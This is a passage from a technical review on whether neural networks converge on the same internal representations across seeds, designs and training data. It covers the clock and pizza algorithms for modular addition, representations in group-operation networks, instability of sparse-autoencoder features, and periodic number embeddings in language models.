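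To test whether these neurons matter, Nandan and colleagues set their outputs to zero. The models' predictions changed substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. The paper reports that zeroing all the other neurons had little effect. This second result is doubtful, because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total. It is more plausible that a universal neuron matters more than an average one, since Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have unusually large weights.

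A search for matching neurons misses any feature that is spread over several of them, so the low share of universal neurons does not mean that the seed determines 95% of what a model learns. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained from different seeds learn the same features but along different directions, and that a rotation aligns one model's features with another's. If so, probes and steering directions should carry over between seeds after a rotation, while findings about particular weights or components should carry over less well. The evidence comes from small models, ranging from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m.

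*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed how versions of Pythia-14M trained from different seeds learned to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. Their performance developed in much the same way, but the layer containing the most important attention heads varied markedly. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that, because of this kind of instability, researchers who find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease should not treat it as an account of the disease until it has recurred across several seeds.

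### Addition on a clock face

Networks trained on modular addition are small enough to reverse-engineer almost completely, so researchers can check whether two seeds produced the same algorithm. In language models, researchers usually know only fragments of a circuit.

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must output their sum modulo $p$. In most experiments $p$ is a prime such as 59 or 113. Each number is a separate symbol to which training assigns a vector, called its embedding, so the network starts with no information about quantity.

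In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task and found that it represented numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm in three steps, which are easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock.

1. The embedding places each number $n$ on a circle, at an angle of $30n$ degrees. The number 10 sits at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and the number 3 sits at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).
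2. The network adds the two angles. It never handles the angles themselves, only the coordinates, so it has to multiply them according to the trigonometric identities $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$ and $\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$. For 10 and 3 this gives (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°.
3. The network scores every possible answer $c$ by how closely its position matches that point. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so the answer 1 gets 1, the answer 2 gets 0.87 and the answer 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

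With 59 numbers on the circle, the runner-up would score 0.99, and a little noise could tip the choice. Networks therefore use several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle of frequency $k$, each number is $k$ places further round than the one before. The score for an answer is the sum over circles:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\Big)$$

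Only the correct answer gets the maximum from every circle.

### The pizza variant

Most parts of a neural network cannot easily multiply two inputs, but attention can. The weight an attention head gives each position depends on the input, so its output contains products of inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with its attention fixed to average the two positions. The network still solved the task perfectly, and its embeddings still formed circles, but it used a different second step.

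This network takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. The midpoint for 0 and 1, which have the same sum, is also at 15°, while the midpoint for 6 and 7 is in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs that sum to 1 have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. These lines cut the disc into slices, which gave the algorithm its name. The network then doubles the angle, which turns both 15° and 195° into 30°, the position of the number 1.

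A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$ and ordinary neurons can compute absolute values. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by checking the outputs for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) then analyzed how neurons carry out this step and found that they "compute numerical integration", in the words of its subtitle.

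The two algorithms give different scores:

$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad \text{pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w=2\pi k/p$. The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It shrinks as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle.

| Sum with 12 hours | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
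|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a pizza network with a single circle cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their pizza network only one circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%. A network with ordinary attention, which they identified as a clock, got 100% with three.

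They also tested which formula better fitted the pizza network's scores when they isolated one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula 75%.

Whether a network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm depended mostly on its design rather than on chance. Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share to learn the clock. Because the training data were always the same, the algorithm was contingent on design, in the terms of the evolutionary debate.

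Networks can learn the task without circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to perfect accuracy, and by their measure only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In other networks the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular embeddings a robust regularity and cites this study among seven. The measure was strict, since it required the four main directions of the embedding to be almost perfect waves. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other also produces looping curves, so some networks with such curves may have used the same waves in a less tidy arrangement.

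### From clocks to shuffled cards

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Shuffles of five cards also form a group, called $S_5$, with 120 members. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to predict which single shuffle has the same effect as two given shuffles in succession, and did the same for six other groups.

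They proposed that the networks use representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The simplest useful one for shuffles, the sign, is a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces the shuffle and −1 if an odd number does. An odd shuffle followed by an even one gives −1 × 1 = −1, so the result must be odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible answers. Representations with larger matrices can single out the answer.

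1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and is largest when $c=ab$.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The clock algorithm is therefore a special case, and choosing a representation means choosing a frequency.

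Chughtai and colleagues checked their account by ablation. The network they studied most closely used the sign representation and the standard representation, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices. When they removed the standard representation of the product from the network's activations, the error rose above that of random guessing. Removing directions that the algorithm does not use left the error unchanged.

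Chughtai and colleagues then retrained the network on shuffles of five cards from 50 random seeds. Most often a network learned two representations, typically the same two, but some learned more. Networks learned another set of 4 × 4 matrices and two sets of 5 × 5 matrices less often, and never learned a set of 6 × 6 matrices. Networks of both designs fitted the general algorithm on all seven groups. The researchers concluded that their results support "weak universality", in which networks share underlying principles, but not "strong universality", in which they share the particular features and circuits.

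Chance affected which representation each network learned, but some representations were more likely than others. The size of the matrices could not explain the difference, because networks learned the standard representation much more often than the other one with 4 × 4 matrices. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives a likely reason. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, while one for the other needs at least 100. When all the representations are ranked by a related measure of the resources they need, from least to most, the order matches how often networks learned them, from most to least.

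Wu and colleagues also reconciled two competing descriptions of what these networks do. Chughtai and colleagues had found that neurons respond to entries of the matrix, while *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) described neurons on the same task as sorting shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the second card to the fourth place. According to Wu and colleagues, both descriptions are correct but incomplete. In the standard representation, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors, one per card, and shuffling the cards rearranges the vectors in the same way. A neuron that tracks one of these vectors responds to entries of the matrix. It also responds identically to all shuffles that send a given card to the same place, and those shuffles form a coset.

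The researchers tested their account by writing a program that used it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They ran the program on 100 networks trained from random starting weights on shuffles of five cards. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but for about half it could guarantee nothing, even though those networks also answered correctly. Many of the networks it failed on did differ internally from the account. Some lacked part of the expected set of neurons, and others had neurons that did not line up as the account requires. The networks with misaligned neurons had larger weights and higher training error, which suggests that they had settled on a worse solution.

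All 100 networks had the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, but only 55 fitted the full description. A researcher who generalized from the full circuit of one network would have been wrong about 45 of the other 99 if that network was among the 55, and about at least 55 of them if it was not.

### One algorithm or several?

Two 2025 papers with overlapping authors argue that the clock and pizza algorithms, which had become a standard counterexample to the universality hypothesis, are consistent with it.

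*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, because 91 = 7 × 13, any whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

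A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can do something similar with approximate lists. On a circle of frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 is one more than twice 59. If the correct answer is 20, the five highest-scoring answers are 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34. On a circle of frequency 3, neighbours differ by 20, and the top five are 39, 0, 20, 40 and 1. Again, only the correct answer is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues call these lists approximate cosets, and they argue that clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention all work by intersecting them. They compare the variants to programs that search a graph in the same order but store the list of places to visit differently.

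Under this account, McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and the networks they trained matched this prediction. They could also replace the neurons with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, usually with no loss of accuracy. They do not know why networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every possible frequency, about $p/2$ of them, when adding either an embedding or another layer cuts this to a handful.

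Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the shapes that the activations form. Under the clock account, the neurons after attention should receive points on a circle, and under the pizza account, midpoints that fill a disc. Across hundreds of trained networks, both designs produced discs, and the two were almost indistinguishable statistically. Even the clock network published by Zhong and colleagues produced a disc. A third design, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened projection of that torus, so the team suggests that networks learn either one universal shape or a projection of it.

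The discs are strong evidence that the original clock account does not describe the first layer of these networks, but the networks are still not identical. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the score for the correct answer varied for reasons other than the distance between the inputs. On their scale, a pure pizza would be near 0 and a pure clock near 1, and their two example networks were at 0.17 and 0.85. Something in the design still changed how the networks handled inputs on opposite sides of the circle, though the difference now seems to be one of degree.

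Whether to describe the networks as having one mechanism or several depends on what the description has to predict. A researcher who knows the shared algorithm can predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will use, and knows to look for waves in its neurons. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing how strongly its scores depend on the distance between the inputs. Neither description predicts which frequencies a network trained from a given seed will use, so researchers have to measure them in each network.

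A description can also be so general that it fits all these networks, such as "they add numbers". The approximate-coset account is specific enough that it could have failed, because a network that had memorised a table of answers would not have a few clean frequencies, and the number of frequencies would not follow a logarithm. The case is weaker for group operations in general. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets explain all groups, but these studies tested only the extremes, modular addition and card shuffles, and not the groups in between.

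Unlike language, modular addition is completely regular and has an exact solution, which also favours agreement between seeds. If networks trained on it from different seeds still differ in their frequencies, representations and circuit details, language models are unlikely to differ less.

### Chance in the measuring instrument

In language models, researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the first one's activations. An SAE rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

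$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping nearly all entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ stands for one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. An SAE is itself a trained network, so it has its own random seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's random seed matters. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations of the same model, in the same order, and changed only the SAEs' starting weights. They then matched features one-to-one between the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the features' input weights and once using their output directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same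 partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

For Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per SAE, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so a researcher could not have identified them by looking for uninterpretable ones.

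The language model was identical in every comparison, so all of this variation came from the SAEs. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on an English model and another on a Chinese model and finds that 30% of the features match. Given these figures, the two models could still have exactly the same features. To detect an effect of the corpus, the researcher would also have to train several SAEs on each model and measure how well their features match.

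The amount of overlap depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found the lowest overlap with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. An older type, which instead penalises the total activity of the features, was more consistent. Overlap also fell with SAE size and rose with longer training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined what happens to the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature had a close match in the other 95. About 52% were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The average feature recurred in about three quarters of the other SAEs. These figures suggest that features recur more consistently than Paulo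 and Belrose found, but the two studies are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and a different part of a different model, and required only the output directions to match.

The unstable features mattered less. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features fire less often. They also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

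The unstable features differed from seed to seed, but together they spanned nearly the same region of activation space each time. Different sets of directions can span the same region, so SAEs trained with different seeds may choose different sets. To test whether this could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they found in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that this can cause instability, though not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

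The team also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of their features could still score well, but a much smaller share of the features recurred across seeds. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned than a plausible description is.

Seed dependence can be reduced, but with tradeoffs. The older type of SAE had almost no unstable features in these experiments, but it reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately. Ten times the usual amount of training helped, but left about 8% of the features unstable. Pooling features from several SAEs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the pooled features that recurred most reliably and briefly trained a new SAE from them, which was almost as accurate as an ordinary one. Anyone comparing two language models could build such an SAE for each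 before checking which features the models share.

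## How language models represent numbers

Networks that learn nothing but modular addition often place numbers on circles. Language models learn about numbers mainly from ordinary text, and their representations of numbers are also periodic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) compares these representations across many models and finds two kinds of similarity. The first appears in every system studied, including a plain table of how often each number occurs. The second makes it easy to tell, for example, whether a number is even. It appears only in some systems, depending on the training data, the design of the network and the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

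### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, and the model learns a separate embedding for each. Nothing in the token for 14 marks it as even or places it next to 15, so any such order has to come from training. To look for it, Fu and colleagues put the embeddings in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. If $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$, and there are $N$ numbers, the component at period $T$ is

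$$F_{1/T}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)\,e^{-2\pi i n/T}$$

and the power at that period is its squared length, $\|F_{1/T}\|^2$. If even numbers had systematically different embeddings from odd ones, the power at period 2 would be high. A spike is a period with much more power than the periods next to it.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models of other designs, such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. They call this convergent evolution because very different systems arrived at the same pattern under shared constraints, namely the text and the way it is split into tokens.

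The same spikes appeared when the team used no model and replaced each number's embedding with its frequency in the training corpus, so a system can acquire them just by recording how common each number is. The frequencies probably have these spikes because people favour round numbers. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, analysed Dutch, English, German and French texts and found that a number's frequency depends heavily on its size and its roundness. They relate roundness to three arithmetical properties, which they call 10-ness, 2-ness and 5-ness. Different designs converge on the spikes, but the spikes are probably contingent on text by people who count in tens.

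### Reading off the remainder

The expression $n \bmod T$ means the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, so 14 mod 10 is 4. For a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict $n \bmod T$ from the embedding of $n$. A linear probe scores each possible remainder with a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant, then picks the remainder with the highest score. The team tested each probe on numbers left out of its training, so it could do well only if numbers with the same remainder shared a region of the embedding space that contained few other numbers.

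Fu and colleagues call shared spikes "spectral convergence" and shared success on the probe test "geometric convergence". The second name can mislead because each model gets its own probe, so success in two models shows that both contain the same information, not that they share a geometry.

The two properties are related through averages. Suppose we sort the numbers into classes by remainder. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of class $r$, let $\mu$ be the average of all the embeddings, and let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$, which all repeat every $T$ numbers. Then

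$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2$$

The power therefore depends only on how far apart the class averages are. A probe's ability to separate the classes also depends on how widely each class scatters around its average, which $\Phi_T$ does not measure.

Fu and colleagues prove that spikes are necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to find $n \bmod T$. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, no linear probe can do better than guessing. But for any $T$, there are embeddings with arbitrarily high power on which no linear probe beats guessing by more than a tiny margin.

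The first part is slightly too strong. When the power is zero, all the class averages coincide. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class average, so no linear probe can classify every number correctly, but one can still beat guessing. For example, if four even numbers sit at −3, 1, 1 and 1 on a line and four odd numbers all sit at 0, both averages are 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly. Spikes are still necessary for clean separation, which is what matters in these experiments.

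An example with the numbers $n$ from 0 to 7 and $T=2$ illustrates the second part. The remainder $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The block $m$ is 0 for the first pair of numbers, 1 for the second pair, and so on. Each embedding is a single number, $e(n)=r+Bm$, where $B$ sets the distance between blocks.

| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
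| $m$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $e(n)$ with $B=0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| $e(n)$ with $B=1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

At period 2, the Fourier sum adds the embeddings of the even numbers and subtracts those of the odd ones. The two totals are 0.6 and 4.6 when $B=0.1$, and 6 and 10 when $B=1$. They differ by 4 in both cases, so the power is $4^2/8=2$. This is a visible spike, since the power at the nearest other frequencies is 0.006 when $B=0.1$ and 0.59 when $B=1$.

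When $B=0.1$, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.3 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.3, so a threshold at 0.65 classifies all eight correctly. When $B=1$, the even numbers lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the odd ones at 1, 2, 3 and 4. A threshold at 0.5 classifies one even number and all four odd ones correctly. Raising it to 1.5, 2.5 and then 3.5 gains one even number and loses one odd number each time, so no threshold classifies more than five of the eight correctly.

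The general proof works the same way. On a line, a linear probe for $T$ classes can only cut the line into at most $T$ stretches and assign one remainder to each. If the remainders come round in order, every full cycle within a stretch contains just one number with the assigned remainder, and each cut can add at most one more correct answer. This gives

$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac{1}{T}+\frac{T-1}{N}$$

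For the last digit of 1,000 numbers, the limit is 10.9%, when guessing gives 10%.

In the example, the variance between the classes is 0.25 for both values of $B$, while the variance within them rises from 0.0125 to 1.25. The ratio of between-class to within-class variance therefore falls from 20 to 0.2. Real embeddings have many dimensions, so Fu and colleagues looked for the direction in which this ratio is largest. They compared a transformer and an LSTM trained on the same data. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its largest ratio was about a hundred times smaller.

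### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues next changed the training data and kept the network the same. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on some 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. In some runs they replaced the numbers in the text. In others they left the text alone but restricted which tokens could influence one another. They scored the probes by

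$$\kappa=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

so that guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100. The table gives the scores for reading off the last digit.

| Training condition | Signal removed | Probe score at $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | some interaction between numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | distant context | 72.0 |
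| At most two numbers per sequence | most interaction between numbers | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | all but nearby context | 51.7 |
| One number per sequence | all interaction between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | all but one neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | link between numbers and the words around them | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random by overall frequency | everything except frequency | chance |

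All these models had nearly the same spikes as the original, even the one trained on redrawn numbers. How often each number appears is enough to produce the spikes, but the probe requires information about the contexts in which each number appears.

That information comes from at least two sources. One is the surrounding words. People say "about 50" more readily than "about 47", and Jansen and Pollmann define roundness by how often a number appears in approximations. A model given only one number at a time can still learn from such words, and it scored 45.0. The other source is nearby numbers, as in lists and tables. The swapped data keep these sequences but attach them to unrelated text, and the score was 28.8. With either source alone, the score is far below the original 85.4.

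Each score is an average over three seeds and ten ways of splitting the numbers. If the seeds rerun only the probe, not the language model, differences of a few points between models could be chance. The fall from 85.4 to 28.8 is very unlikely to be chance, and the scores also rise steadily as the window lengthens.

The probe can also miss information that the embeddings contain. In the original model it scored 85.4 for the last digit (87% accuracy) but only 63.5 for the remainder on division by 5 (71% accuracy). A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5, so the second accuracy could have been at least 87%. But a linear probe would have to give numbers ending in 0 and numbers ending in 5 the same label, and it cannot do this accurately if other numbers lie between the two groups.

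### Network design and optimizer

The training data alone do not determine whether a model passes the probe test. Fu and colleagues also trained two other recent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which replace ordinary attention with a running memory that takes less computation to update. They used two optimizers (the algorithms that turn prediction errors into weight changes), the long-established AdamW and the newer Muon.

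| Design | Score at $T=10$ with Muon | Score at $T=10$ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Neither optimizer was better for every design. The 13-point gap for the transformer is large enough that anyone comparing corpora would have to keep the optimizer the same.

The LSTM, which the team trained only with AdamW, stayed near chance. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw frequencies, which suggests that its embeddings captured little about numbers beyond how common they are. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to four made no difference, but adding a residual stream like a transformer's raised the score at $T=10$ to 39 and the score at $T=2$ to 85. So the failure came from the lack of a residual stream, and comparing only the standard LSTM with the transformer could not have identified that cause.

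Two classical methods that learn from neighbouring words fell in between. On the same corpus, word2vec scored 29.3 at $T=10$, and PPMI, which is computed directly from how often words appear together, scored 27.1.

### Number representations in large models

Language models trained by different laboratories converge on representing the remainders that are easy to see in decimal notation, and larger or newer models also represent others. Fu and colleagues probed eight models, from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. All eight scored above 98 for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 3, GPT-2 was at chance, while Llama-3-8B scored 99.8. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, with 84.4.

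In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that number representations are almost perfectly universal. They compared the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. For each pair of models, they measured how closely the similarities between number embeddings in one model matched those in the other. The match was consistently closer for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens. This is evidence that the models share a geometry, which probes trained separately on each model cannot show.

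They also report that all the models share the same 63 strongest Fourier frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which agreement was perfect, which makes the result less striking. Still, random tokens did not show the same agreement.

When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. Depending on the layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. This suggests that the later layers use the pattern, though it is not a practical way to improve a model's arithmetic because the researchers had to supply the right answer.

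At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, does not fit this pattern. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that assumes wave-like embeddings, and it recovered the exact value of almost every number in most of the models they tried. The probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings look little like waves. Yet the model's arithmetic matches that of the others, with errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions.

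Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so their later comparison does not include this exception. They also note that all their models learned mainly from English. Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands and mix two kinds of numeral, and these experiments don't show whether a model trained mainly on either language would develop the same representations.

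### Learning from addition alone

A model can also learn separable remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on sums alone, with two seeds for each optimizer.

In one set of runs, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into blocks of three. Both optimizers produced sharp spikes and near-perfect probes for 2, 5 and 10. The reason lies in how the blocks work. To add 412,700 and 105,600, a model has to add the last blocks, 700 and 600, write 300 and carry 1. Then it adds 412, 105 and the carried 1 to get 518. Each block of the answer is therefore a sum that wraps around at 1,000:

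$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the blocks being added and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. These models use the same vectors to read numbers and to score possible answers, so the task shapes the embeddings directly. Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, a pattern that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers fits the wrap-around exactly.

In the other runs, every number and answer was below 1,000, so each fitted in one token and no sum wrapped around. The spectra of the learned representations now varied with the random seed and the optimizer, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model trained from one seed eventually learned to add pairs it had not trained on, but the model from the other seed never did.

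Experiments with six-digit sums confirmed the role of the tokenizer. A tokenizer that split the numbers into blocks of three digits produced the usual spikes and probe scores, while one that gave most of these numbers a single token produced neither. So even when two models learn the same sums, whether they converge can depend on how their tokenizers split the text.

The periods a model learns depend on the number base. In models trained on six-digit sums, probes were perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for periods 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. Models trained in base 16 had peaks at arbitrary frequencies, and probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues explain this by the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 (2 × 5) and 15 (3 × 5) split into factors with no common divisor and 16 does not. This fits all three bases, but sums in base 16 wrap around too, so the argument about blocks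 would seem to predict at least a period of 2. With only three bases tested, the explanation is best treated as a conjecture.

Fu and colleagues conclude that models can learn separable remainders in two ways, either from the text surrounding numbers or from sums that wrap around. This is a fuller convergence than the spikes show, because the two kinds of training data have so little in common. But both use decimal notation, and the experiment with base 15 shows that the periods depend on it.

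### Circles from word statistics

Months and years also have regular arrangements inside language models, and for these there is a mathematical account of how text produces them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ the probabilities of each alone. The quantity

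$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by coincidence. Earlier work had shown that methods such as word2vec approximately choose word vectors $w_i$ whose dot products $w_i\cdot w_j$ match $M_{ij}$.

For months, this number depends mostly on the interval between them. January and February go together about as often as June and July do. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months along by the same amount changes nothing. The vectors for the months must then have dot products that depend only on the interval, and points on a circle do. If month $m$ sits at an angle of $30m$ degrees, the dot product of months $m$ and $m'$ is

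$$\cos 30m\,\cos 30m'+\sin 30m\,\sin 30m'=\cos 30(m-m')$$

One circle produces only one pattern of dot products, but the real statistics can be built up from several. If $C(d)$ is the value of $M$ for months $d$ apart, it can be written, up to a constant, as a sum of waves, $C(d)=\sum_k a_k^2\cos(30kd)$. This assumes that no wave has a negative weight, a condition the paper later relaxes. Each wave then contributes its own circle:

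$$w_m=(a_1\cos 30m,\ a_1\sin 30m,\ a_2\cos 60m,\ a_2\sin 60m,\ \dots)$$

Months that are further apart in the year are less likely to occur together, so the slowest wave has the largest weight, and the months appear mainly as a single circle with smaller ripples. Years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The curve of years in the word vectors has kinks at the two world wars because the large number of articles about those years breaks the symmetry.

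The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence statistics for every pair of months with the values expected by chance. Other words still carry information about the order because many are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues also prove that erasing a fixed number of entries in these statistics has less and less effect as the number of seasonal words grows.

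This is a reason to expect convergence between models trained on different corpora. Two corpora with no sentences about months in common can still produce the same circle, as long as both describe a world with seasons. The exact sizes of the ripples can differ because they depend on how quickly the association between months weakens as the months get further apart. The proof covers only word vectors. For full language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes fit.

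The theory also helps explain Fu's two kinds of convergence. Dividing by $P_iP_j$ removes the effect of word frequency, so the theory does not cover spikes that come from frequency alone. Redrawing every number at random removes any special association between a number and other numbers or words. The theory then predicts no arrangement by remainder, and the probe did fall to chance.

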